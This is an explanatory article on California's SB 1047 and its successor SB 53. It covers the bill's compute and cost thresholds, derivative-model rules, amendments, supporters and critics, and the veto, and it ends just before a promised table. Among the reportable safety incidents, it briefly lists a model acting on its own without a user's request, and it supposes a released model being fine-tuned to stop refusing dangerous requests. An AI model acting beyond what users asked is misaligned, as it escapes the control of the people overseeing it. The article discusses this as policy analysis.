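# How disputed definitions shaped California's SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53

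## What SB 1047 would have required and how it changed in 2024

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against disasters on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Its full title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced it in February 2024, the Legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The following year, California enacted a different law on the same subject, SB 53.

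Much of the fight over SB 1047 was about what its terms meant. People disagreed about which models it covered, who would be responsible for a modified copy of a model, which disasters counted and how careful a company had to be.

### Training, computing power and open weights

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how an input, such as a question, is turned into an output, such as an answer. To train a model, computers run it on huge quantities of data and adjust the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve.

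Engineers measure the computation used to train a model in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the total for a training run is a rough measure of how much computing power went into the model. SB 1047 set its main threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The bill also regulated computing clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second, and a cluster of exactly that size would need about eleven and a half days at full capacity to reach the threshold. The most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the threshold amount, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing in June.

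Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, which changes its weights and so its behavior. It can take far less data than the original training, as a comparison by the committee's staff suggests. Leaked specifications, which the staff thought roughly right but not entirely reliable, put the original training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). OpenAI's guidance was that a model's behavior starts to shift after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or around 200,000 tokens. If both figures are right, the amount of data needed for a noticeable change is about one 65-millionth of the amount used in the original training.

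Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access, which they can monitor and cut off. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and fine-tune the model. People in the 2024 debate usually called these open-weight models "open source." The committee's staff noted that publishing the weights lets independent experts inspect a model. It also lets anyone alter the model for harmful purposes, and the developer cannot recall copies that have been downloaded.

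### A chain of defined terms

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), is the enrolled bill, the version that both houses passed and that went to the governor. Its main provisions are linked, and each depends on a definition.

SB 1047 would have applied to "covered models", which ordinarily meant models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a computing cost above $100 million. The company, nonprofit or individual that trained a covered model was its "developer". Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model on a large enough scale became the developer of a new one, while smaller modifications produced a "covered model derivative". Developers would have had some duties before training began and others before release. Most of these duties concerned a class of outcomes called "critical harm", and many required "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law.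 The state Attorney General could have sued developers who failed to meet their duties.

A dispute over the definition of "covered model" could therefore decide whether a developer had any safety duties under the bill. A company that trained a model from scratch for $90 million would have had none, however dangerous the model turned out to be, because the model would not have been covered. The whistleblower section was a partial exception. It would have protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, covered or not, but only if their employer had developed a covered model.

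### What a developer would have had to do

The first duties applied before training started. The developer had to have cybersecurity protections against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers such as state-backed hackers. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy or derivative under its own control. This duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. The developer also had to consider that a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

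The central document was the safety and security protocol, the developer's written plan for managing the model's risks. It had to:

- set out protections that would satisfy the duty of reasonable care if they worked;
- identify a testing procedure for the model and its derivatives, and explain how the tests dealt with later modifications;
- describe the conditions under which the developer would order a full shutdown;
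- state its requirements precisely enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed them.

The developer would have had to name senior staff responsible for compliance, review the protocol every year, publish a redacted copy and give the Attorney General the full version on request. The bill let the developer decide what the tests would contain. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher who backed the bill, considered it a strength that the bill imposed no particular design or test.

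A second set of duties would have applied before a developer released a model or used it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance, so using a new model only on internal projects would have triggered them too. Under the bill, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the procedure. It also had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill prohibited both release and use beyond those three purposes.

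From January 1, 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report. A chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer would have had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of the incident or of facts that made it reasonable to believe one had occurred. Theft of the model's weights, a critical failure of controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request would have counted as an incident, even if nobody was injured, provided the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

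The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved state regulations and guidance, and a consortium would have planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others without the money to build their own.

### What the state could do about a violation

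The largest fines would have depended on the price of the computing power used to train the model. A developer could have been fined up to 10 percent of that price for a first violation and up to 30 percent for each later one. For the cheapest model that could qualify through its original training, those limits would have been about $10 million and $30 million. For a billion-dollar training run, they would have been $100 million and $300 million.

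People debating the bill often overlooked that these fines would have applied only where the violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The text the California Legislature passed listed injunctive relief separately, without mentioning harm, so the Attorney General could have asked a court to order compliance before anything went wrong. It also listed damages, including punitive damages, separately. Cluster operators and auditors would have faced fixed fines, starting at up to $50,000 and capped at $10 million for related violations.

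### Sponsors and opponents

Wiener was the bill's author, which in Sacramento means the legislator who carries it. Its three sponsors, the outside groups that promoted it, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The last group also appears in the committee's list of supporters as Economic Security Project Action.

The California Chamber of Commerce led the registered opposition, writing for a coalition of trade associations. Other opponents included the technology industry groups TechNet, the Chamber of Progress, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Consumer Technology Association and the Software and Information Industry Association. The June register also lists some less obvious opponents, such as the Flasher Barricade Association. Two digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy,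 registered as supporting the bill if amended.

The Chamber complained that the bill regulated a technology instead of its high-risk uses, was vague, and exposed developers to liability for misuse they could not foresee. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered that the requirements were "not onerous" because they applied only to models developed with more than $100 million of computing and broadly matched procedures that the large developers already claimed to follow. This reply addresses cost better than vagueness, since a requirement that costs most companies little can still leave the few it binds unsure how to comply.

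The companies became more vocal as the bill advanced. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among those that mobilized against it, along with Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and two California Democrats in Congress, Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, supported the bill. Anthropic, a developer the bill would have regulated, proposed amendments, several of which were adopted. *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* (Ghaffary, 2024) reported that Anthropic then concluded the bill's benefits "likely outweigh the costs".

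### From the first draft to the veto

Lawmakers amended SB 1047 ten times between introduction and final passage. The dates and votes below come from the legislative tracker FastDemocracy's record of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee hears and approves it | 9–0 |
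| May 21 | Senate passes it | 32–1 |
| June 18 | Assembly privacy committee approves it with a rewrite | 8–0 |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it with amendments; new texts follow on August 19 and 22 | 11–3 |
| August 28 | Assembly passes it | 48–16 |
| August 29 | Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
| September 29 | Governor Newsom vetoes it | |

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for the April hearing, describes a version that worked quite differently from the enrolled bill. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a "hazardous capability", meaning an ability to enable one of the listed disasters. A developer that could do so certified this "positive safety determination" under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the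 Frontier Model Division, and was exempt from most of the other duties. Otherwise, it had to adopt safeguards, train the model and test again. This version did not yet have a $100 million floor. It covered any model that was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as one that was.

The same staff began their comments with the difficulty of defining AI. They quoted the Congressional Research Service, which said that a legal definition must be broad enough to survive changes in the technology and narrow enough to make clear whom the law affects. Nearly every other term in SB 1047 raised the same problem.

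By early June the drafters had added the cost floor and renamed the sorting step the "limited duty exemption". The Chamber of Commerce called the exemption a catch-22, since a developer had to test a model to know whether it qualified, but could not train the model until it knew. The Chamber overstated the problem, because as the Senate Judiciary Committee described the scheme, a developer who could not make the determination could still train the model with safeguards, so long as no unreasonable risk remained. But the Assembly privacy committee's staff agreed that judging a model before it exists made little sense, and saw no good reason to excuse some very large models altogether.

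The June rewrite therefore removed the exemption and applied the same duties to every covered model. It replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm" throughout. It also limited the shutdown duty to derivatives the developer controlled, and closed a loophole that would have let a company copy its own model onto other hardware and call the copy an exempt derivative. It forbade developers to release a dangerous model, whereas the older text required them to "refrain" from doing so, which arguably meant only that they should try. From 2028, it would also have required a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before any release.

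The enrolled bill replaced that certificate with the annual audit, which starts two years earlier but is not required before launch. The late amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division and gave oversight and enforcement to the Attorney General. The largest fines had been based on the full cost of developing a model, excluding labor, but were now based only on the cost of computing power. Kohler reported that some advocates believed amendments had weakened the bill by dropping the criminal penalties for perjury, narrowing enforcement before harm occurs and replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care".

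The Assembly voted 48 to 16 for SB 1047 on August 28, according to the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), which names the members on each side. Ghaffary, writing for Bloomberg that evening, reported the vote as 41 to 9. Neither source explains the difference. Both sides have seven more votes in the official count, so Ghaffary may have taken the count while members were still adding their votes, but this is a guess. The Journal records no changed votes on SB 1047, though it does for some other bills that day.

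The bill went to Newsom on September 9, and he vetoed it twenty days later. The last entry in FastDemocracy's record lists the Senate's consideration of the veto as pending.

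## Covered models: which AI systems the bill reached

The enrolled bill's double test for a newly trained model, 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, came out of several rewrites. Wiener's first draft had no dollar figure, and it reached models trained with far less computing if they performed about as well. The test changed as follows:

| Version in 2024 | Computing test | Other way to qualify | Cost floor |
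|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | More than 10^26 FLOP "in 2024" | Similar benchmark performance, or similar general capability | None |
| April 16 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Enough computing to match a 10^26 FLOP model of 2024 | None |
| June 5 | More than 10^26 FLOP | None | Over $100 million |
| June 18 | More than 10^26 FLOP; a new state division sets the figure from 2027 | None | Over $100 million |
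| August (enrolled) | More than 10^26 FLOP; the Government Operations Agency sets the figure from 2027 | None | Over $100 million |

### The benchmark clause

Wiener chose 10^26 FLOP because nobody was known to have trained a model that large. In a statement that the Senate Judiciary Committee reproduced in its April analysis, he put the largest existing models at about 10^25 FLOP. He wrote that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing used to train it, although performance on any single task is harder to forecast. He added that safety tests had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities in existing models, so developers of much larger models could not rule out such capabilities without testing. By this reasoning, testing should start at 10^26 FLOP, though a model above that threshold might well be harmless. President Biden's executive order on AI used the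 same figure for its reporting requirements. The main issue in Newsom's veto was whether computing power is a good enough proxy for danger.

A fixed number of operations also goes out of date. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2027 might match one trained with 10^26 in 2024. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the drafters included the benchmark clause to address this. Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. The February text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered a model if one could reasonably expect it to score about as well as a model above the threshold. It also covered a model that fell short on a particular benchmark but was "of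 otherwise similar general capability".

In the February wording, "in 2024" came directly after the FLOP figure, so a literal reader could conclude that the computing test covered only models trained during 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff explained in a footnote that the phrase was left in by mistake during earlier editing, and that Wiener had agreed to remove it.

By March 20 the drafters had rewritten the benchmark clause to cover any model trained with enough computing power that one could expect "similar or greater performance" to that of a 10^26 FLOP model in 2024. The new wording, which the California Legislature kept in the April 16 text, dropped the reference to general capability and fixed the standard at 2024 performance. If, for example, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved every year, the clause would have reached models trained with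 about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026. The law would have covered more models as the technology became more efficient, without an amendment.

A developer could not easily tell whether the clause applied. The bill's duties began before training, when a developer knows how much computing it plans to use but can only predict how the model will score. Heim and Koessler, whom *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) quotes, list early measurement and outside verification among the advantages of computing thresholds. A forecast of benchmark scores has neither advantage. Developers also had no known 10^26 FLOP model to compare with. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff asked who would decide which benchmarks were commonly used, and concluded that the definition lacked clarity. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained of "little to no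 certainty" about what the definition meant in practice, and predicted that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year.

### Ball, the Foundation for American Innovation and Mowshowitz

Dean Ball, who writes a newsletter on AI policy, criticized the clause within days of the bill's introduction. The clause applied to any model that performed well enough, whatever its training budget, so Ball argued that it would regulate startups along with large corporations. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who broadly supported the bill and had reviewed it section by section, replied that at most three existing models (GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Claude) could plausibly qualify and that no open-weight model came close. He allowed that Meta and the French company Mistral might have to start worrying if OpenAI took a long time over its next model, but said that small startups would not.

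Mowshowitz and Ball were partly talking about different years, since Mowshowitz counted models that existed in early 2024 and Ball was worried about later ones. In the comments under the original essay, a reader who worked for a small Californian AI company pointed out that training a covered model cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that anyone who could spend that much could afford a compliance team. Ball answered that such models would soon cost much less, barring a shock such as a war in Taiwan or a widespread rise in energy costs.

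In a later post answering objections to the bill, Mowshowitz accepted that the clause might apply to many more companies by 2027. He still thought it should, because using less computing to build a model does not change what the model can do. The disagreement was therefore over whether a small company should have safety duties once it can cheaply build a model as capable as the best of 2024. The clause was written to impose duties on such companies, and Ball objected to that.

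The Foundation for American Innovation made a narrower complaint in *California’s Push to Regulate AI goes too Far* (2024). It accepted that the 10^26 threshold alone was unlikely to burden startups anytime soon, since training at that scale cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But it argued that the word "similar" made a clear threshold vague. A smaller model might do worse than a frontier model on every benchmark and still have "similar general capability", and regulators would decide what that meant. The foundation wanted the language removed.

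Its post appeared on May 29 and quoted the February wording, which the drafters had replaced more than two months earlier. Even the February text relied on industry best practices and standard-setting organizations for the meaning of "similar", rather than leaving it to regulators. But the post's main point still holds, because under the April text a company training a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP could not be sure whether the bill applied to it. With a compute threshold alone, the company would have known immediately.

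### The $100 million floor

In the June 5 amendments, the drafters dropped the benchmark clause and added the cost floor, which Senator Wiener had announced beforehand. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, according to *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*, a report in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

The floor protected small firms well. A company that planned to spend $20 million on computing no longer had to predict benchmark scores or ask what "similar" meant. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024) had already estimated that very few US companies had probably spent $100 million on one training run, whereas many had passed $10 million. When a commenter listed the amendments, starting with the removal of the benchmark clause, Ball agreed that the bill had improved a great deal. The remaining objections were to unclear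 safety standards, unpredictable liability and the proposed Frontier Model Division.

Mowshowitz was dismayed by the amendments. *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (Mowshowitz, 2024), posted the next day, focuses on the change of one word from "or" to "and". Previously, the bill covered a model if it passed the FLOP test or performed as well as one that did. Under the amendments, a model had to pass the FLOP test and cost more than $100 million to train. "Where the law previously strengthened over time, now it weakens further," Mowshowitz wrote. Cheaper computing would let developers train ever larger models for less than $100 million, and better algorithms would make each of those models more capable. The $100 million threshold would also rise with inflation from 2026. Mowshowitz's later *Guide to SB 1047* opens with a summary that sorts developers by how much they spend on computing.

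How much this mattered depends on which models become dangerous first. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post preferred the phrase "mildly weakened" because the most expensive models would probably be the first to show dangerous capabilities, and the bill still covered the companies building them. Another argued that the floor does no harm if the first hazardous model is very expensive, and that governments would then have time to act before $100 million is enough to build another. The same commenter said the floor would fail if a hazardous model arrived very soon or after a sudden advance in algorithms, but thought this less likely.

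Mowshowitz also argued that falling below the floor would spare a developer only some paperwork. By the time a given model cost only $100 million to train, somebody else would have trained a bigger one, and the cheaper model would have qualified for the limited duty exemption anyway. This argument stopped holding twelve days later, on June 18, when the Assembly privacy committee approved the rewrite that abolished the exemption. From then on, falling just below the floor spared a developer all the duties that applied just above it.

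Opponents of the bill also objected to the cost floor. In a June coalition letter, signatories including the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) complained that a company whose model crossed the line would be "regulated in perpetuity", while a competitor could train a model six months later, at lower prices, and escape regulation altogether. They were right that the text fixed the cost at the time of training, but the benchmark clause would have covered the competitor's model. The letter's first signatory, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, had attacked that clause as anticompetitive because, as Mowshowitz summarized the argument, it denied smaller models of equal performance the benefit of cheaper compliance. Chilson had thus objected both to exempting cheaper models and to treating them the same as equally capable, more expensive ones.

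Some criticism rested on misunderstanding. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that better algorithms would make a fixed FLOP threshold "quickly expand" to cover many more models. The opposite is true, because a model that needs fewer operations falls further below a fixed threshold. The clause that would have covered such a model had been removed two weeks earlier. The firm's interviewer suggested that an Apple Macintosh G4 from the 1990s would have met the bill's parameters. This confuses total operations with operations per second. At a billion operations per second, roughly what Apple advertised, a G4 would need about three billion years to perform 10^26 operations.

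### What 10^26 FLOP costs

The cost of a training run depends on how fast the chips work in practice and what an hour on one of them costs:

cost = (total FLOP ÷ useful FLOP per second ÷ 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

A GPU is the type of chip that developers use for training, and a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so this estimate counts only useful FLOP. Meta got about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second from each of its Nvidia H100 chips when it trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model released in July 2024. At that speed, 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million GPU-hours. A model trained with that much compute is covered if the price is above $1.44 per GPU-hour. At $2, training costs about $139 million and the model is covered, but at $1.40 it costs about $97 million and a model with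 the same weights and abilities is not covered.

The chip and number format matter as much as the price. In March 2024, Clark calculated costs for H100s using 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process, and for the older A100 chip. The third and fourth rows below use those assumptions, and the last row combines the 8-bit speed with the lower price.

| Assumptions | GPU-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Cost | FLOP that $100 million buys |
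|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, $2.00 an hour | 69 million | $139 million | 0.7 × 10^26 |
| 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, $1.40 an hour | 69 million | $97 million | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Clark's H100 with 8-bit numbers, $2.00 an hour | 35 million | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Clark's A100, $0.80 an hour | 148 million | $119 million | 0.8 × 10^26 |
| H100 with 8-bit numbers, $1.40 an hour | 35 million | $49 million | 2.1 × 10^26 |

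The last column gives the computing a developer could buy before reaching the floor. Where that figure is above 10^26, only the dollar test determines whether a model is covered. By Clark's arithmetic, the figure was already above 10^26 for anyone training on H100s in the 8-bit format about ten weeks before the drafters added the floor. Mowshowitz expected the market as a whole to pass that point before the end of 2024, and noted that Clark expected Nvidia's next chip, the B100, to cut costs much further.

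The bill counted an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. By switching formats, a developer could roughly halve the cost of a run without changing its FLOP count, and so take the model outside the bill's coverage. Even finding the H100 speed that Clark used took some inside knowledge. Nvidia's datasheet lists a speed twice as high, based on a shortcut that developers generally cannot use in training, and Clark remarked that the datasheet does not contain enough information for a reader to work this out.

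### "Reasonably assessed by the developer"

The enrolled text had the developer do this calculation, using the average market price of cloud computing when training began, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". Because the rule used market prices, a company with its own data centers or a large discount from a cloud provider could not avoid coverage by citing its lower costs. The June 18 rewrite set the pricing date at the start of training, so a developer could know whether its model was covered before its first duties applied, and a fall in prices during training would not change the result.

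The rule also settles some of Midha's questions about what counts toward the $100 million. Researchers' salaries and the price of data do not count, because the text refers only to the cost of computing. It is less clear whether earlier runs count if a developer makes dozens of small experimental runs, abandons a large one and then trains the model it releases. The natural reading is that only the computing that produced the released weights counts, but the California Legislature did not say so.

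The definition also did not specify which market's prices to average. Cloud companies charge different rates for different chips and for short and long rentals. One developer might use an hourly on-demand price and another the price of a year's reservation. If those were $2.00 and $1.40, the first would have a covered model and the second would not, and a court might find both assessments reasonable. The Attorney General would presumably have had to show that a developer's figure was unreasonable, which is harder than showing that a better one existed. The coalition letter predicted that the state would have an incentive to search companies' finances for covered models they had not declared. An official price list would have reduced both the ambiguity and this incentive, but the definition did not provide for one.

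### The power to change the FLOP figure

The June 18 rewrite made the proposed Frontier Model Division responsible for updating the FLOP figure by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. Staff at the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection saw reasons to lower or raise it. Better data and designs might one day make a 10^25 FLOP model capable of causing a critical harm. Or 10^26 FLOP models might prove harmless, and there would be little sense in testing them once models reached 10^28 or 10^29 FLOP. Any change had to reflect technical developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and target the models posing the greatest risk of critical harm. When the August amendments abolished the division, the power passed to the Government Operations Agency, whose regulations needed approval from the Board of Frontier Models. If the agency missed the 2027 deadline,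 the original figure would stay in force until it acted.

Tech Brew (2024) reported that Wiener cited this power in a July letter responding to Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator. The power was limited because the agency could not change the dollar threshold. Raising the compute threshold to 10^27 FLOP would have removed many models from the bill's coverage, but lowering it to 10^25 would have had very little effect. At $2 an hour and the speed used above, a 10^25 FLOP model costs about $14 million to train, so it would have stayed outside the bill whatever compute threshold the agency chose. Once $100 million bought more than 10^26 FLOP, lowering the compute threshold could not have brought in any more models.

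The committee's staff recognized part of this problem. They wrote that the Legislature might have to change the $100 million floor if training a 10^26 FLOP model came to cost less than that and such models proved broadly capable of causing critical harms. Yet they justified lowering the compute threshold by the possibility of a dangerous 10^25 FLOP model, which the mechanism they proposed could not have covered. The floor was reassuring for small companies, since no regulator could bring them under the bill later. But it also meant that while a regulator could quickly narrow the bill's coverage if large models proved safe, extending it to dangerous models below the floor would require slower action by the Legislature.

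### Which computing counts

The enrolled bill did not define "training", and modern models go through several stages that one might or might not include.

**Post-training.** Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, which they call pre-training. They then train it further, for example by rewarding correct answers, to make it more useful or better at reasoning. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the first stage and 4 × 10^25 for the second, the total exceeds the 10^26 threshold, but neither stage does on its own. The Foundation for American Innovation described the threshold as a measure of pre-training alone. The bill's text does not support that limit. It refers to the computing used to train the model, and it reserves "fine-tuning" for further training of a model that is already covered. The better reading therefore adds the two stages together, though a developer could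 have argued otherwise.

Some training text is synthetic data, which other models generate, and generating it also takes computing. A developer that spends 6 × 10^25 FLOP on producing data and another 6 × 10^25 on training is over the threshold only if both count. The phrase "trained using" suggests that only the training counts, although the model's abilities depend on both.

In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one. The small model can gain much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computing. If only its own training counted, it would fall well short of the threshold. It also would not obviously be a covered model derivative, because it has its own weights and is not a copy. The benchmark clause might have covered it based on its performance, but nothing in the enrolled text clearly did.

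**Computing at the time of use.** A model can also give better answers by using more computing power on each question, which doesn't count as training under any reading. OpenAI released o1-preview, a model built to reason at length before answering, on September 12, 2024, three days after SB 1047 reached Newsom's desk.

These gaps also existed outside California. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, which proposes rules for this kind of counting, notes that a 2025 federal framework for controlling exports of model weights used the same 10^26 FLOP threshold.

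### Counting the models above the line

In May 2024 the Foundation for American Innovation expected the largest models to cross the 10^26 threshold that year or the next. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used to train models, has since projected how many will pass various thresholds, and concluded that any law with a computing threshold must either cover many models or raise the threshold over time.

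Outsiders can only estimate how much computing went into a model. To find models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI reviewed recent releases from companies known to have enough hardware, among them Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and ByteDance. For lesser-known developers, it searched benchmark results for scores at least as good as those of the weaker models known to have passed 10^25. Researchers therefore sometimes have to infer a model's computing from its performance, the comparison that SB 1047's drafters abandoned as too uncertain. Epoch can accept some errors in its database, but a company deciding whether it has legal duties, or a state deciding whether to sue, needs a firmer answer.

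Epoch's conclusion also supports a more favorable view of the $100 million floor than Mowshowitz took. As computing got cheaper, the floor would have automatically raised the amount of compute a model needed to be covered, so the number of covered models would have grown more slowly than under a fixed FLOP threshold. The floor would have exempted models in this way even if nobody had shown that they were safe.

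## Derivative models: who answers for a modified copy

Suppose a company trains a covered model, adds safeguards and publishes the weights. A second company downloads a copy and fine-tunes it until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Someone then uses the altered copy to attack a power grid. The second company knows best what changed, but it may be tiny, anonymous or abroad. The first company has the money and staff to test for danger, but once the weights are public it cannot see who has them or how they are used.

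SB 1047 assigned responsibility according to the amount of fine-tuning. Anyone who did enough to create a new covered model took on a developer's duties for it. If the result was only a derivative, the original developer's duties extended to it. The person who made the derivative had no duties under the bill, though ordinary negligence and criminal law still applied.

The enrolled text therefore defined a "developer" as whoever "performs the initial training of a covered model", either from scratch or by fine-tuning above the threshold. Until June 2024 the word had meant anyone who created, owned or otherwise had responsibility for a model, with exceptions for computing clusters, app developers and end users. Staff at the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the exceptions were open to abuse. They asked whether OpenAI would stop being a developer if it bought a cluster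 and trained its next model there. The new definition removed that possible loophole. It also dropped ownership as a criterion, so a company that bought finished weights would not obviously have become their developer.

### From 25 percent to $10 million

The drafters set a numerical threshold on June 5 and later changed it twice. Between the two changes, Anthropic (2024) proposed a different threshold in a letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

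| Date in 2024 | Fine-tuning that took a copy out of the derivative category |
|---|---|
| June 5 text | More than 25 percent of the FLOP used to train the original |
| June 18 committee rewrite | 3 × 10^25 FLOP or more |
| July 23, Anthropic's proposal | $10 million or 10 percent of the original's cost, whichever was greater |
| August 15 amendments, in print August 19 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP or more, costing over $10 million |

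MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* presented the 25 percent rule as a clarification of which models counted as derivatives. For an original trained with 10^26 FLOP, 25 percent is 2.5 × 10^25, close to the fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP that replaced it. The two rules diverge for larger models. If the original took 10^27 FLOP, a fine-tuner could have used 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP under the percentage rule before becoming responsible, but only 3 percent of the original's compute under the fixed one. The fixed threshold was easier to apply because fine-tuners know how much compute they have used but may not know how much went into the original.

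Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm writing about the July 3 text, described the test in FLOP alone. The August 15 amendments added the $10 million condition. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written by Nathan Calvin for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained that the condition was meant to give small fine-tuners lasting protection. The state's power to revise the FLOP figures from 2027 could otherwise have turned them into developers. That power did not extend to the $10 million threshold, so anyone who spent less would not count as a developer unless the Legislature passed another law.

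Anthropic wanted a line that was "more objective and predictable", and noted that companies rarely did so much fine-tuning on somebody else's model. Its formula set the line at $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. The two amounts are equal for a $100 million original, but for a billion-dollar original, the original developer would have remained responsible for fine-tunes costing up to $100 million. The drafters adopted the $10 million figure, left out the percentage and kept the FLOP test.

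### The developer's own copy

The June 5 text exempted derivative models from most of the bill's requirements, which made sense if the drafters were thinking of a small company adapting a large company's model. But the definition included any "modified or unmodified copy" and did not require that someone other than the original developer had made the copy or was running it. The committee's staff saw that a developer could therefore train a model, copy it unaltered onto different hardware and treat the copy as exempt.

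The maneuver might not have worked. The June 5 text, which LegiPlex reproduces, required the developer of a "nonderivative covered model" to report safety incidents affecting derivatives in its own custody, so the copy would not have escaped every duty. A judge would probably also have been skeptical of the maneuver. Still, the main duties before release fell on the developer of the "nonderivative version", and a company's lawyers could have used that wording to argue that those duties did not cover the copy.

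The June 18 rewrite closed the loophole by making developers responsible for "covered models and covered model derivatives." It made unmodified copies the first item in the definition of a derivative, and classifying a model as a derivative no longer exempted its developer from any obligations. The change also made the original developer responsible for other people's modifications to the model, up to the fine-tuning threshold.

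### How much later training can one developer answer for?

For a model barely above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold came to nearly a third of the original training compute, and the original developer would have had to guarantee the model's safety through any fine-tuning below it. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee's staff wrote. They illustrated the problem by comparing GPT-4's reported 13 trillion training tokens with the 200,000 or so that start to change a model's behavior. Thirty percent of 13 trillion is 3.9 trillion, so if each token takes the same amount of computing, a fine-tuner could have used almost 20 million times as much data as a noticeable change requires and still have produced a derivative.

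The comparison shows how wide the derivative category was, but not where the line should have been. OpenAI's figure was for a noticeable change, which might be only a new tone of voice, and did not measure how much fine-tuning makes a safe model dangerous. If very little fine-tuning can also do that, no threshold would have helped much, because one low enough to catch the dangerous fine-tunes would have turned thousands of hobbyists and small firms into developers with annual audits. The staff kept the number and relied on regulators to revise it as evidence came in, though after August no revision could cover a fine-tune costing under $10 million.

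A developer could deal with part of the problem by trying harmful fine-tunes on its own model before release. Drafts before the June 18 rewrite came close to requiring this, because they counted a hazardous capability even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it. The rewrite deleted that language, but developers still had to plan their tests with later modifications in mind. At $10,000 each, a hundred fine-tunes aimed at bioweapons or hacking would cost $1 million, or 1% of the cost of a $100 million training run. A developer could not afford to try a hundred fine-tunes that cost tens of millions of dollars each. The staff's doubt is therefore least serious for cheap fine-tunes and most serious for those just below the threshold.

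### Four fine-tunes of one model

The enrolled text listed four kinds of covered model derivative:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning;
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, "the cost of which", as the developer reasonably assessed it, "exceeds ten million dollars";
- a copy combined with other software.

Under the August amendments, a fine-tune had to cost more than $10 million to create a new covered model, as intended. But the fine-tuning clause oddly set the same condition for creating a derivative. Read literally, the text left cheaper fine-tunes in neither category.

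The table below applies that reading to four fine-tunes of a model trained with just over 10^26 FLOP. The first three use the price and chip speed from the earlier cost estimates ($2 per GPU-hour and 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second).

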